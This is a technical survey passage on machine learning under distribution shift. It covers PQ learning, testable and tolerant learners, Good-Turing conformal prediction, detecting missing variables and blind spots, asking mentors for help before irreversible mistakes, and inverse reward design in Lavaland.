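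Training a classifier to separate the two samples is not always enough. Kalai and Kanade give an example where every rule is a straight line through the origin that labels points on one side 1 and points on the other 0. The training data contains two opposite points, u and −u, and deployment adds another opposite pair, v and −v. The labels of the first pair don't determine those of the second, so the system must refuse v and −v. However, any line through the origin puts v and −v on opposite sides, so no rule separates the new pair from the familiar pair. Their algorithm, *Slice-and-Dice*, first divides the inputs by the label that h predicts. Each half then contains one familiar point and one new one, which a line can separate.

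### Accepting or rejecting a whole sample

Rejectron's step 2 can be very slow because it amounts to finding the rule in C that makes the fewest errors on an arbitrary set of labels. Kalai and Kanade prove that it is enough to solve an easier task, learning when only one of the two labels is noisy. Even so, a fast PQ learner for rules as simple as "all of these variables are 1" would also solve the problem of learning rules that join such conditions with OR, which has been open since 1984. Later work avoids this obstacle by assuming that the training inputs follow a convenient distribution, such as a Gaussian.

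Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, also ask for less. Their learner receives labelled training examples and unlabelled deployed inputs, as before, but it accepts or rejects the deployed sample as a whole. If it accepts, it also outputs a classifier. It must meet two conditions, each with probability at least 1 − δ:

- **Soundness.** If the learner accepts, the classifier's error in deployment is at most ε.
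- **Completeness.** If the deployed inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs, the learner accepts.

A learner could be sound by always rejecting, or complete by always accepting. When the training and deployment distributions differ, the learner may reject even if its classifier would have done well.

Their general method compares *moments*, the averages of products of up to k input variables. If any moment of the deployed sample differs noticeably from the training distribution's, the learner rejects. Otherwise, it fits a polynomial of degree k to the training labels and outputs its sign. The method works because the squared difference between two polynomials is also a polynomial, so when the moments match, its average is about the same in training and deployment. The method also requires that each rule in C have one low-degree polynomial that is never below it and another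 that is never above it, with a small average squared difference between the two in training.

In the two-rule problem, the average of x2 is 0 in training and 0.2 in deployment. A moment test would therefore reject the whole sample, including the 80% of cases that Rejectron answers correctly.

For linear separators in d dimensions, with Gaussian training inputs and no noise in the labels, Klivans and colleagues give a learner that runs in time d^O(log 1/ε). It uses the training data to locate the boundary between the two labels, then checks that few deployed inputs lie where the remaining plausible boundaries disagree. If almost all training examples have the same label, the boundary is too far away to locate, so the learner instead uses moments to check that few deployed inputs could lie beyond it. For decision trees of size s and uniformly random binary inputs, the running time is d^O(log(s/ε)).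 Not every class can be learned this quickly. For convex regions, any such learner needs time exponential in d, although ordinary learning takes time exponential only in about √d.

### Tolerating small shifts

A moment test can reject a sample because of a negligible change in the distribution. If one deployed input in a million has the value 1,000,000 and the rest average zero, the average rises by 1 even though the total-variation distance is one millionth. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and Vasilyan, 2024) therefore requires a *tolerant* learner to accept whenever this distance is at most a chosen threshold θ.

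Any PQ learner can serve as a tolerant one. Suppose its error and its refusal rate on training-like inputs are both at most 1%, and θ is 5%. It then refuses at most 6% of the inputs in any deployment that a tolerant learner must accept. Engineers can accept the sample if the PQ learner refuses at most 7% of it, which leaves 1% for sampling error, and then use h on every input. Even if h is wrong on every refused input, the total error is at most 8%.

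Goel and colleagues also gave the first PQ learners whose running time is manageable in high dimensions. Their algorithm searches for a polynomial whose average square is far larger over the deployed sample than in training, and refuses to answer on the inputs that cause the difference. For linear separators under the same assumptions, it again runs in time d^O(log 1/ε).

A large shift can be harmless, for example if it moves inputs away from the boundary between labels. In *Efficient Discrepancy Testing for Learning with Distribution Shift*, Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2024) designed learners that must accept whole families of such shifts. One learner handles rules that require an input to be on the correct side of each of k linear boundaries. It checks that few deployed inputs lie close to the learned boundaries and that the inputs are not too spread out. This check takes time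 polynomial in d, k and 1/ε. Training takes much longer, but a company with large computers could train once and let its customers run the check.

### Iterative Chow filtering

*Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, May 2026) gives faster PQ learners. The algorithm first learns a classifier h from the training examples. It then looks for a polynomial p whose average over the accepted deployed inputs is much larger than the training average of |p|, counting only inputs that h labels 1, or only those it labels 0. When it finds one, it chooses a threshold for p above which the deployed sample has at least R times the training sample's share of inputs, and refuses everything above that threshold. It repeats this until no such polynomial remains. Because every refused region meets this ratio, the refusals cover at most about 1/R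 of the training distribution.

The comparison is deliberately one-sided. If training inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1 and deployed inputs between 0 and 1, their averages differ, but every deployed input lies within the training range, so there is no reason to refuse it. Treating the two predicted labels separately has a similar purpose to the first step of Slice-and-Dice.

The earlier polynomial methods needed the average *squared* gap between the upper and lower polynomials to be small. The new algorithm needs only the average gap to be small, and more classes are known to satisfy this at low degree. The table gives running times for constant error and refusal rates.

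| Rules | Training inputs | Iterative Chow filtering | Best earlier PQ learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of a degree-2 polynomial | Uniform binary | Polynomial in d | 2^O(d) |
| Sign of a polynomial of any constant degree | Gaussian | Polynomial in d | Exponential in a polynomial of d |
| Functions of a constant number of linear separators | Log-concave, with unit variance in every direction | Polynomial in d | None |
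| OR of s conditions, each an AND of variables or their negations | Uniform binary | d^O(log² s) | About d^√s |

These running times describe growth, and the exponents can be large. Ignoring constants, log² s is smaller than √s only when s exceeds 65,536.

Under the Gaussian and uniform binary distributions in the table, every region or combination of values has some probability. No input is therefore strictly outside the training support, although a finite sample would almost never include a reading 20 standard deviations from the average. None of the four rows allows a variable that was constant in training. The general theorem is less restrictive and covers the two-rule problem. The polynomial p = 1,000,000·x2 is zero on every training example and a million wherever x2 = 1. The algorithm first refuses any input on which such a polynomial is extremely large, so it refuses every input with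 x2 = 1 at this step. No one has shown that camera images satisfy the theorem's conditions.

If no rule in C is perfect, the guarantee weakens. Chandrasekaran and colleagues prove that for a refusal rate of η on training inputs,

err_Q ≤ λ_test + (λ_train + best training error in C)/η + ε,

where λ_train and λ_test are the training and deployment errors of the rule that does best on both together. If λ_train and the best training error are both 0.5% and η is 5%, the middle term is 20%. It is this large because deployment may consist mostly of the kinds of case that the rule gets wrong in training. Some loss is unavoidable. Goldwasser and colleagues show that if all engineers know is that some rule in C errs on at most 2% of cases in both training and deployment, no algorithm can guarantee that the error and refusal rates are both below 5%.

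### Estimating the chance of a new class

PQ learning assumes that the set of possible labels is known. Suppose instead that an entomologist identifies 1,000 insects from a stream and wants to know how likely the next one is to belong to a species not yet in the collection. If exactly 12 species occur once each, the *Good–Turing estimate* of this chance is

(number of classes seen exactly once) / (number of observations) = 12/1,000 = 1.2%.

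The formula follows from exchangeability, which makes each of the 1,001 insects (the first 1,000 and the next one) equally likely to come last. The last insect belongs to a new species exactly when its species occurs once among all 1,001. The chance of a new species is therefore the expected number of species that occur once, divided by 1,001. The entomologist doesn't know that expected number but can estimate it from the first 1,000 insects, in which 12 species occur once.

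Ordinary conformal prediction can't include a class it has never seen, so it loses coverage as such classes become more common. In an example from *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), half of all new cases belong to unseen classes, so sets designed for 90% coverage contain the correct class at most half the time.

Their remedy, *conformal Good–Turing classification*, allows the prediction set to contain an extra entry meaning "a class not seen before". To decide when to leave this entry out, they turn the estimate into a *p-value*:

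ψ = (M₁ + 1)/(n + 1),

where M₁ is the number of classes seen once among n observations. For the insects, ψ = 13/1,001, or about 1.3%. Under exchangeability, the probability that the next class is new and ψ is at most u can't exceed u. If the entomologist leaves out "new species" whenever ψ is at most 2%, this causes a miss in at most 2% of cases.

That version gives the same result for every insect. A more useful one compares the new insect with the 12 singletons. It uses a score, trained on species seen at least twice, that is high when an insect resembles the common ones:

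ψ = (1 + number of singletons that score at least as high as the new insect)/(n + 1).

If the new insect looks more ordinary than all 12 singletons, ψ is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. If it looks stranger than all of them, ψ is 13/1,001, or about 1.3%. With a limit of 0.5%, "new species" stays in the set if at least five singletons look at least as ordinary as the new insect.

The full method divides the permitted miss rate into three parts. For 90% coverage, it might allow 7% for leaving out the correct class when that class has already been seen, 2% for wrongly leaving out "new", and 1% for wrongly answering only "new". The last error occurs because the method can drop all the known classes when there is strong evidence against them. Every miss is one of these three kinds, so the total miss rate is at most 10%.

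Xie and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with 2,000 observations, raising the chance of a new class from zero to about one in three. The coverage of standard conformal sets fell below the 90% target as new classes became more common, while the new method stayed on target. They also tested both methods on photographs of 2,000 celebrities, using between 2,000 and 6,000 labelled photographs and a target of 80%. The standard method fell short when there were few labelled photographs, because many test images showed people absent from the labelled set. The new method met the target at every sample size.

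Coverage is an average over all cases, so the method may do worse on new classes than on common ones. The proof also assumes that the three-way division is fixed in advance. Xie and colleagues chose it by cross-validation, but coverage still held in their experiments.

### Detecting new categories when their share is capped

In *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees*, Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2018) aim to guarantee that a system catches a set share of new cases, which is a stronger result than reporting that a class may be new. They assume a clean sample of familiar inputs, an unlabelled sample that also contains new categories, and a known upper limit on the share of new inputs in the second sample.

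Start with any novelty score. Let F₀(t) be the share of familiar inputs with a score of at most t, and define F_new(t) and F_mix(t) in the same way for new inputs and for the mixed sample. If a share α of the mixed sample is new, then

F_mix(t) = (1 − α)·F₀(t) + α·F_new(t),

so

F_new(t) = [F_mix(t) − (1 − α)·F₀(t)]/α.

Engineers can measure every term on the right-hand side except α. Suppose α is 10%, and 90% of the clean sample and 81.5% of the mixed sample score no higher than some threshold t. Then F_new(t) = (0.815 − 0.81)/0.1 = 5%. Without any labelled examples of a new category, the engineers can calculate that a detector rejecting everything above t catches 95% of new inputs and also rejects 10% of familiar ones.

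The calculation works even for a poor score, but a poor score causes more false alarms. If a representation merges new inputs with familiar ones, the two groups have the same scores, and catching 95% of the new inputs means rejecting 95% of the familiar ones. Rare categories are also hard to measure, because dividing by α, the share of new inputs, turns an error of 1 percentage point in F_mix into 10 points when α is 10% and 100 points when α is 1%. Overestimating α at worst causes extra false alarms, as long as new inputs tend to score higher than familiar ones, but underestimating it can set the threshold too high, so that the method misses more new inputs than promised.

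### Rare things and changed sources

The methods need different data, and each relies on something that stays the same between training and deployment.

| Method | Labels needed | Unlabelled deployment data | What must stay the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| PQ learning | Training examples | A sample | The correct rule, which must belong to C |
| Testable learning with distribution shift | Training examples | A sample | The correct rule, which must belong to C; the efficient versions also assume a type of training distribution |
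| Open category detection | A sample known to contain only familiar categories | A mixed sample with a capped share of new categories | The distributions of familiar and of new inputs, from the mixed sample onwards |
| Conformal Good–Turing | All earlier observations | Only the input to classify | The whole source, since old and new cases must be exchangeable |

Only the last method needs full exchangeability, and that assumption lets it work without a deployed sample. The singletons are informative about unseen species because both are rare members of the same population. If the entomologist moves to a stream on another continent, where every species is different, the old collection still gives an estimate of 1.2%, but the true chance that the next insect is new is 100%. A car that has made 1,000 stops, all on dry summer roads, has encountered one type of surface 1,000 times and none exactly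 once, so its Good–Turing estimate of the chance of a new surface is zero, even on the first icy morning.

The estimate is valid again once the count comes from the new source. If the entomologist identifies 100 insects from the second stream and 30 species appear exactly once, there is about a 30% chance that the next insect from that stream belongs to a species not found among those 100.

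## How can an agent tell from outcomes that its model lacks a variable?

At the clinic described earlier, a new influenza strain raised the share of coughing patients who developed pneumonia from 5% to 30%, and no check on the inputs could detect the change. A clinic that follows up its patients would soon notice it. At the new rate, about six of the next 20 coughing patients would develop pneumonia, but if the old model were right, the chance of six or more cases would be about 0.03%. An agent, meaning a system that acts repeatedly and observes the results, can run such checks continually.

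### Contradictions and improbable results

In a deterministic world, two trials can be enough. Let x be the recorded part of the state, u the unrecorded part and a the action, so that the reward is r = R(x, u, a). If the agent takes the same action twice in the same recorded state and receives 0 the first time and 1 the second, no function of x and a fits both results, so u must have differed. The argument assumes accurate records and a fixed rule R. (If the rule changes over time, the missing variable is time.)

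Finding no contradictions proves much less, because the missing variable may have been constant so far, or the agent may never have tried the action that would expose it. When the state is a camera image, exact repeats are rare, so the agent needs a further assumption to detect contradictions. For example, it can assume a limit L on how fast rewards change with distance between states. Two rewards then contradict each other if they differ by more than L times the distance between their states.

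When outcomes are noisy, a contradiction becomes an improbable result. If a model predicts that an action succeeds 99% of the time, the probability of exactly three failures in ten independent tries is

120 × 0.01³ × 0.99⁷ ≈ 0.0001.

Suppose an agent monitors 10,000 combinations of state and action, tries each one ten times, and raises an alarm when an action with a predicted success rate of 99% fails three times. Even if every prediction is correct, the agent should expect about one alarm by chance. If an alarm is not due to chance, the predicted rate is wrong, but the cause may not be a missing variable. If the true success rate were 70%, with no variable missing, three failures in ten tries would occur 27% of the time.

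The order of the failures can also suggest a missing variable. If each try has the same chance of failing, all 120 ways to place three failures among ten tries are equally likely, and only eight put the failures in a row. Failures that repeatedly occur in a row therefore suggest an unrecorded cause that lasts for a while, like a cold spell.

### Asking an expert for the variable

An outcome that contradicts an agent's model doesn't identify the missing variable. Innes, Lascarides and colleagues (2018), in *Reasoning about Unforeseen Possibilities During Policy Learning*, imagine an agent that grows barley and has learned which grain and fertiliser work best. One year the crop is deformed. A neighbour explains that a fungus spreads in high temperatures and that fungicide prevents it. The agent was unlikely to discover the fungus or the fungicide by planting more barley. Even after learning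 about the fungus, it has no record of which earlier fields were infected.

*Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness* (Innes and Lascarides, 2019) extends this to tasks with many steps. The agent starts with an incomplete list of variables and actions, and it can't observe a variable until that variable is on the list. After each step, it tries to fit a reward function to all its data, using the variables it knows affect the reward. If no function fits, it asks the expert to name another variable that affects the reward. The expert names one, even if several are missing, and the agent asks again if there is still no fit.

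The agent also looks for contradictions in the expert's advice. When the agent performs badly enough, the expert tells it that another action would have been better in the last step. If the expert recommends action a over a′ on one occasion and a′ over a on another that looks identical to the agent, the agent asks which variable differed.

Innes and Lascarides prove two guarantees that hold if the best policy always finishes the task eventually. First, the agent's reward function eventually equals the true one in every state the agent can reach with the actions it knows. Second, the agent's long-run performance comes within the expert's tolerance β of the best policy's. The second guarantee also requires that, for every variable, changing that variable alone sometimes changes the best action.

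Neither guarantee ensures that the agent learns every variable or action. In one experiment, a robot that had to fetch coffee started out knowing only one of six variables and one of four actions, and still learned to behave optimally. But when the expert was more tolerant (β = 0.5 instead of 0.1), the robot never learned that it could pick up an umbrella, because getting wet reduced its reward too little for the expert to intervene. The method also worked on a factory task with 774,144 combinations of state and action.

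The guarantees depend on deterministic rewards and on a truthful expert who knows the whole problem. With noisy rewards, the agent would ask for a missing variable after the first random fluctuation. An expert who had never heard of the new feature couldn't name it. The guarantees also apply only in the long run, so they don't limit how much damage the agent does while it gathers outcomes that contradict its model.

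### Blind spots

Experts can help even if nobody can add the missing variable to the system. *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) aims to predict where an agent trained in a simulator will make serious errors in the real world. Its example is a driving simulator without ambulances. An agent with no feature for ambulances represents a road with an ambulance and a road without one as the same simulator state, although the car should pull over only when there is an ambulance. A simulator state is a *blind spot* if the agent's action is unacceptable in at least one of the real states it represents.

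Under this definition, one report of an unacceptable action proves that a state is a blind spot, but the state could still be one after any number of reports of acceptable actions. For example, if the action is wrong in 3% of the real cases, 100 randomly chosen cases have about a 5% chance of all looking fine.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues collect a limited number of such reports, estimate how noisy they are, and train a classifier to predict blind spots in states that the expert never reviewed. The agent asks for help whenever the classifier predicts a blind spot. The method works only if blind spots are correlated with features the agent records. For example, an agent that can't recognise ambulances may still record the size and colour of vehicles.

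The results depended heavily on how the expert gave feedback. One test used a version of FlappyBird in which flying high near copper pipes is dangerous, but the agent can't tell copper from steel. In this test, the expert objected only to the more serious errors.

| When the agent asks for help | Reward | Share of steps with a query |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 12.66 | 100% |
| Never | −316.17 | 0% |
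| At blind spots learned from corrections of its own flights | −125.44 | 14% |
| At blind spots learned from expert flights, with a later review of the agent's choices | −373.46 | 5% |

Corrections removed more than half of the loss with few queries. Expert flights followed by a review did worse than no help, because a good pilot flies low near copper pipes and never enters the states where the agent makes mistakes. In a second game, a classifier trained on randomly chosen states was much more accurate than one trained on corrections, but Ramakrishnan and colleagues note that people would not realistically give feedback on randomly chosen states.

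### Surprise in learned world models

An agent can also check its predictions without an expert. A *world model* is a network that predicts what the agent will observe next from its history and its latest action. Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2023), in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, use the errors of such a model to detect lasting changes in the environment. The model forms a description z of the present moment twice, once from the history h alone and once from the history and the current image x. The *surprise* is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two, which is zero if they are identical and grows as they differ:

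surprise = KL[ p(z | h, x) ‖ p(z | h) ].

Choosing a fixed threshold for this score would take some idea of how large the changes will be, so Zollicoffer and colleagues compute a new limit at every step. They raise an alarm if

surprise > KL[ p(z | h, x) ‖ p(z | h₀) ] − KL[ p(z | h, x) ‖ p(z | h₀, x) ],

where h₀ is an empty history. The right-hand side measures how much the image helps a model that has no history. In a familiar environment, the history already predicts most of what the image shows, so the surprise might be 1 and the limit 6 − 2 = 4. After a change, the history misleads the model and the image alone may make little sense to it. If the surprise rises to 5 and the limit falls to 6 − 4 = 2, the agent reports a change.

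Researchers trained agents on grid puzzles, Atari games and simulated robots, then altered each environment and recorded 300 episodes. In unaltered environments, the new method's false-alarm rate was at most 1%. An earlier detector, RIQN, averaged 31% on the Atari games and 28% on the robots, even with tuned settings. The time the new method took to detect a change varied widely.

| Change | Average delay (steps) | AUROC |
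|---|---|---|
| Atari Freeway: cars become invisible | 0.01 or less | 0.99 or more |
| Walking robot: high friction | 5.9 | 0.99 or more |
| Walking robot: low friction | 17.3 | 0.961 |
| Humanoid robot: low friction | 59.8 | 0.748 |
| Four-legged robot: high damping | 112.9 | 0.507 |

The agents saw only images, and no single image shows friction or damping, so the model had to infer these changes from how the robots moved. The low-friction results are encouraging for black ice because they show that a change in an unrecorded variable can be detected from its effects. But a car may need to detect the change in fewer than 17 steps, and for the four-legged robot the score was hardly better than chance.

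Surprise can also come from gaps in the agent's experience. One agent learned to cross a room from left to right and never saw the back of the door, so it later reported the back of the door as a change. The method classified 49% of transitions correctly in that test, compared with 91% when the agent had trained from both sides of the room.

An agent's habits can also keep it from noticing a change. In one puzzle in Balloch's *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2024), lava that used to end the episode becomes safe to walk on and opens a shortcut. The lava looks the same as before, so an agent has to step on it to learn that it is safe. An agent with the same kind of world model never found the shortcut.

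Later work uses surprise to choose actions. In *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection* (Jing and Boularias, 2025), a robot plans by predicting the results of its actions, with a penalty for every predicted state that looks unlike the training data. With the best penalty for each task, the average final distance from the goal fell from 1.39 to 1.01 for moving a rope and from 9.23 to 5.37 for moving a cloth, though each average covers only five scenes. The penalty keeps the robot away from states where its predictions are unreliable, but also from new states that might be useful.

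*World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues, 2025) treats surprise as a sign of faulty sensors. Its driving agent uses the combination of sensors that produces the least surprise in its world model and ignores the others. In simulations with added glare, blocked views and other noise, this kept performance higher than several alternatives did. But the agent would also ignore a sensor that was surprising because it was the only one that detected ice.

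### States the agent did not know existed

An agent that detects a new situation must still decide how much to value it. *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives an answer with a regret bound. The agent starts with a list of known states, which the paper calls its *aware domain*. It plays T episodes of H steps each, always from the same starting state. If it reaches a state that isn't on the list, it permanently adds it.

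The new state starts with the average value of the known states, so if three known states have values of 2, 4 and 6, it starts at 4. The learning algorithm keeps an optimistic upper bound on the value of each state and chooses the action with the highest bound. The average works as an upper bound if new states are truly no better than the average known state. Zhu and colleagues call this the *homeland condition* and assume it is very likely to hold. They prove that using any fixed fraction of the average could make the bound too low.

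*Regret* is the total reward that the agent loses, compared with the best policy, over all T episodes. With S states and A actions, Zhu and colleagues prove that with high probability it is at most of order

√(H³SAT) + H⁴SA + H²S√T,

leaving out logarithmic factors. This grows more slowly than T, so the average loss per episode approaches zero. The last term is the price of not knowing the states in advance. It is √(HS/A) times the first, which makes it ten times as large for 100 states, 10 actions and 10 steps per episode.

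The bound also requires the very strong assumption that every action in every state has at least a minimum probability of leading to every other state in a single step. With 10,000 episodes of 10 steps and a permitted failure probability of 5%, that minimum is about 0.4%, so there can be at most 244 states. The agent then discovers every state within √T episodes, here 100, almost regardless of what it does. No real road network works like this, and the assumption rules out irreversible mistakes, because the agent can always get back.

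The homeland condition is plausible for ice, which is worse than an average road. But because the agent starts from the average, it at first treats ice as an ordinary road and lowers the value only after bad results. The method also assumes that the agent can recognise a new state. If the agent represents ice and dry asphalt as the same state, it never adds ice to its list.

### When the first mistake is irreversible

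Some mistakes are irreversible only for the agent. A robot arm that pushes an object off a table can't pick it up again, but a person can. Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *When to Ask for Help*, train agents to detect and avoid irreversible states and to ask for help if they enter one. Their method needed fewer human interventions than existing methods.

Learning from outcomes fails if nobody can repair the damage. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* illustrates this with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to a reward of 1 on every later step, the other leads to a reward of 0, and nothing indicates which is which. For any strategy, there is a version of the problem in which the agent has at least a 50% chance of choosing wrongly, and it sees the result too late to use it.

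Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, therefore give the agent a mentor. At each of T steps, the agent sees an input x and either acts or asks the mentor, who shows what they would do. Each action avoids catastrophe with probability μ(x, action), which the agent never observes. The agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe over all T steps is the product of these probabilities. Regret here is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's.

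To apply the mentor's answers to new inputs, the agent needs an assumption that Plaut and colleagues call *local generalization*. If π(x) is the mentor's action for x, then for all inputs x and x′

|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L·‖x − x′‖.

In words, copying what the mentor did in a similar situation is almost as safe as asking again.

Plaut and colleagues prove that if the share of steps on which the agent queries its mentor shrinks to zero, then in the worst case the regret approaches 1, so catastrophe is nearly certain even though the mentor is perfectly safe. Their proof divides the inputs into many small sections, each with its own safe action. With a million steps, 10,000 sections, L = 1 and 1,000 queries, at least 9,000 sections never get a query, and the agent has to guess in each. A wrong guess adds an average chance of catastrophe of only about 1/40,000 per step, but wrong guesses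 affect about 450,000 steps, and the chance of surviving them all is below 1 in 10,000.

The guarantee returns if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. For two possible actions, the class must either have a finite Littlestone dimension (a stricter relative of the VC dimension) or have a finite VC dimension while the inputs are not too concentrated in any small region. The algorithm follows a standard learning method, asks at random from time to time, and also asks whenever the current input is too far from every earlier query in which the mentor chose the action it is about to take. The learning method limits the number of mistakes, and the distance rule limits the cost of each. With n-dimensional inputs,

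regret is of order T^(−1/(2n+1)), and the number of queries is of order T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)),

leaving out logarithms and factors that don't depend on T. The regret and the share of steps with a query both approach zero as T grows.

The share of steps that use queries can fall very slowly. For one-dimensional inputs and a million steps, the formula gives about 100,000 queries, or 10% of steps. For ten-dimensional inputs it gives about 720,000, or 72%, and the share would not fall to 10% until 10⁴² steps. The constants could change these numbers a lot, but camera images have far more than ten dimensions.

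The local generalization assumption also determines which new features the guarantee covers. If the distance measure reflects visible ice, an icy road is far from every earlier query, so the car asks the mentor for help. A road with black ice looks the same to the car as one it has already asked about, so the distance is zero and the car doesn't ask. A mentor who knows about the ice would act differently on two inputs that look identical to the car, which violates the assumption. Plaut notes that a distance based only on the size of a spot on an X-ray may also violate the assumption if the risk of cancer jumps once the spot exceeds 3 mm.

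In that first model, the agent's only goal is to avoid catastrophe. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extend the approach to agents that also pursue rewards, can permanently change their environment, and never get a reset. They prove that the number of queries and the total reward the agent loses relative to the mentor both grow more slowly than T. An agent can therefore become nearly self-sufficient without first trying the fatal action.

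The proofs assume that the agent computes distances exactly, which Plaut calls unrealistic. He also reports a test in the video game CoinRun with an agent that had always found the coin at the right-hand end of the level. When the coin was elsewhere, the agent ran past it. Having the agent ask for help when its most likely action had a low probability worked fairly well. More elaborate novelty detectors did no better than asking at random, perhaps because a small coin in a new place is a subtler change than the changes those detectors were designed for.

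Without a mentor, the agent needs a safe fallback, such as doing nothing. Plaut describes a result with Sarah Liaw in which the agent earns zero for abstaining and can measure how far each state is from its training data. The agent acts in states close to those data, where rewards are positive, and extends this region as the planned number of steps, T, grows. Its total loss again grows more slowly than T if rewards change gradually with distance and states arrive independently from one distribution. An abrupt drop in reward, as when a wet road freezes, would break the first condition unless the distance measure also reflects the change.

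## What should an agent do when its reward says nothing about a new feature?

An agent that learns from outcomes receives a reward that reflects the new feature, but many agents follow a reward function that a designer wrote in advance, with terms only for the features the designer thought of. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) makes the general point that a designer's preferences are too complex to specify exactly, so the agent optimises a proxy that approximates them.

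*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) studies this problem in a simulated world called Lavaland. A designer, Alice, wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She writes a reward function and checks the robot's behaviour on a map of dirt and grass. The deployed map also contains lava, which destroys the robot. Alice's reward has no penalty for lava, so a robot that follows it literally may take a short cut across the lava.

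The reward of a path ξ is a weighted sum of its features. If n counts the cells of each type on the path, then

w·φ(ξ) = w_target·n_target + w_dirt·n_dirt + w_grass·n_grass + w_lava·n_lava.

Every path on the training map has n_lava = 0, so Alice could set w_lava to −1,000 or +1,000 without changing the reward of any path, and the robot would behave identically in every test. Dry-road data left the coefficient c in the stopping-distance formula undetermined for the same reason. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that adding a constant to the features doesn't change their method's conclusions, so a feature with the same total on every training path is just as uninformative, even if that total isn't zero.

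### Treating the reward as evidence

Their solution is for the robot to treat Alice's reward as evidence about what she wants, in light of the environment she wrote it for. They assume that designers tend to choose rewards that lead to good behaviour in the training environment, as judged by the designer's true weights w. The robot infers w in three steps:

1. Plan on the training map with Alice's stated weights w̃, and record the average feature counts φ̃ of the resulting paths.
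2. For each candidate w, calculate how likely Alice would have been to write w̃ if w were her true weights:

   P(w̃ | w) = exp(β·w·φ̃) / Z(w).

A higher β means a more reliable designer. Z(w) sums the same expression over every reward she could have written. Multiplying the likelihood by the prior P(w) and rescaling gives the posterior P(w | w̃).

Suppose Alice must choose between two rewards. One sends the robot over 10 dirt cells and the other over 6 grass cells, and she chooses the first. If the penalty is 1 for each dirt cell and 3 for each grass cell, the routes have total penalties of 10 and 18, and with β = 0.5 she would make this choice 98% of the time. If the grass penalty were also 1, she would make it only 12% of the time. If the robot initially considered both grass penalties equally likely, it should now be 89% confident that the penalty is 3.

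Neither percentage depends on w_lava, because both routes have n_lava = 0. The robot becomes more certain about grass, but if the prior treats the weights as independent, the posterior for lava is identical to the prior, whatever lava weight Alice wrote.

Calculating Z(w) exactly requires solving a planning problem for every reward Alice might have written, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues either use a random sample of rewards or treat Alice's reward as if she had demonstrated the resulting behaviour β times.

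### Planning for the worst case

The robot also has to use its uncertainty when it plans. Suppose the short path to the target crosses 4 dirt cells and 2 lava cells, while the long path crosses 10 dirt cells. Dirt costs 1 per cell, and the robot considers three lava weights equally likely. (Both paths reach the target, so its reward is left out.)

| Lava weight | Short path | Long path |
|---|---|---|
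| −10 | −24 | −10 |
| 0 | −4 | −10 |
| +10 | 16 | −10 |
| Average | −4 | −10 |
| Worst case | −24 | −10 |

A robot that maximises the average reward crosses the lava, just as it would if it took Alice's missing penalty to mean zero. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead draw a set of weights from the posterior and choose the path with the best worst case:

ξ* = argmax over ξ of [ min over sampled w of w·φ(ξ) ].

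This robot takes the long path, and its reward is guaranteed to be at least −10 if the true weights are in the sampled set. However, its choice depends heavily on the prior. If the lowest lava weight in the set were −2, the short path's worst case would be −8, and the robot would cross the lava.

Worst-case planning also needs a reference point. Suppose the robot measures every path relative to the short one. The short path scores 0 under all three weights, and the long path scores 14, −6 or −26. Because the long path's worst case is below 0, the same rule sends the robot across the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared several reference points, including the robot's starting position, which tends to keep it in place when it is very uncertain. They found that the average feature counts from training worked best. They suspect this is because their training and test maps were similar,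 and expect the right choice to depend on the situation.

They also found it much more reliable to take the worst case separately at each step. Otherwise, if there are several new types of terrain, a single sampled w has to assign low reward to all of them. When the robot takes the minimum at each step, a different sample can do this for each type.

### Experiments in Lavaland

The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and lava covered 5% of the test maps. The researchers measured how often the robot entered lava. In the first and simplest condition, the robot had a feature that indicated lava, but Alice's tests never activated it. In the second, the robot had two sensors that agreed on every training cell, but on lava cells one reported grass and the other reported the target. The cautious robot reliably avoided the lava in both conditions, and in the second it went to a target on which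 both sensors agreed.

The harder conditions replaced the lava feature with 50 numbers per cell, drawn from a distribution that depended on the cell's terrain. Alice fitted a linear reward to 1,000 examples of familiar terrain, with values of +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. Her examples left some combinations of the 50 weights undetermined, so plausible sets of weights could assign lava different rewards even though no weight was specific to lava. The cautious robot avoided lava about as well as it had with the lava feature.

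In the last condition, Alice defined the reward on the output of a classifier that recognised only dirt, grass and the target. All the methods did much worse, partly because the classifier was fairly likely to label at least one lava cell as the target. If it gives lava and the target the same features, the reward w·φ is the same for both under every w. No reward function in the posterior then makes lava worse than the target, so worst-case planning leads the robot into it. Caution about rewards, like any check on a representation, works only if the new feature changes what the robot computes from its input.

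Changing the representation may still not be enough. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that their method would fail if it described terrain by red, green and blue values, because a linear reward on colours is unlikely to fit Alice's preferences. On their maps, the target is yellow, grass is green and lava is red. Yellow is red plus green, so any linear reward that gives 1 to pure yellow and −0.2 to pure green must give 1.2 to pure red. Lava would then get a higher reward than the target, and no prior over linear rewards could include Alice's true reward.

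### How much caution?

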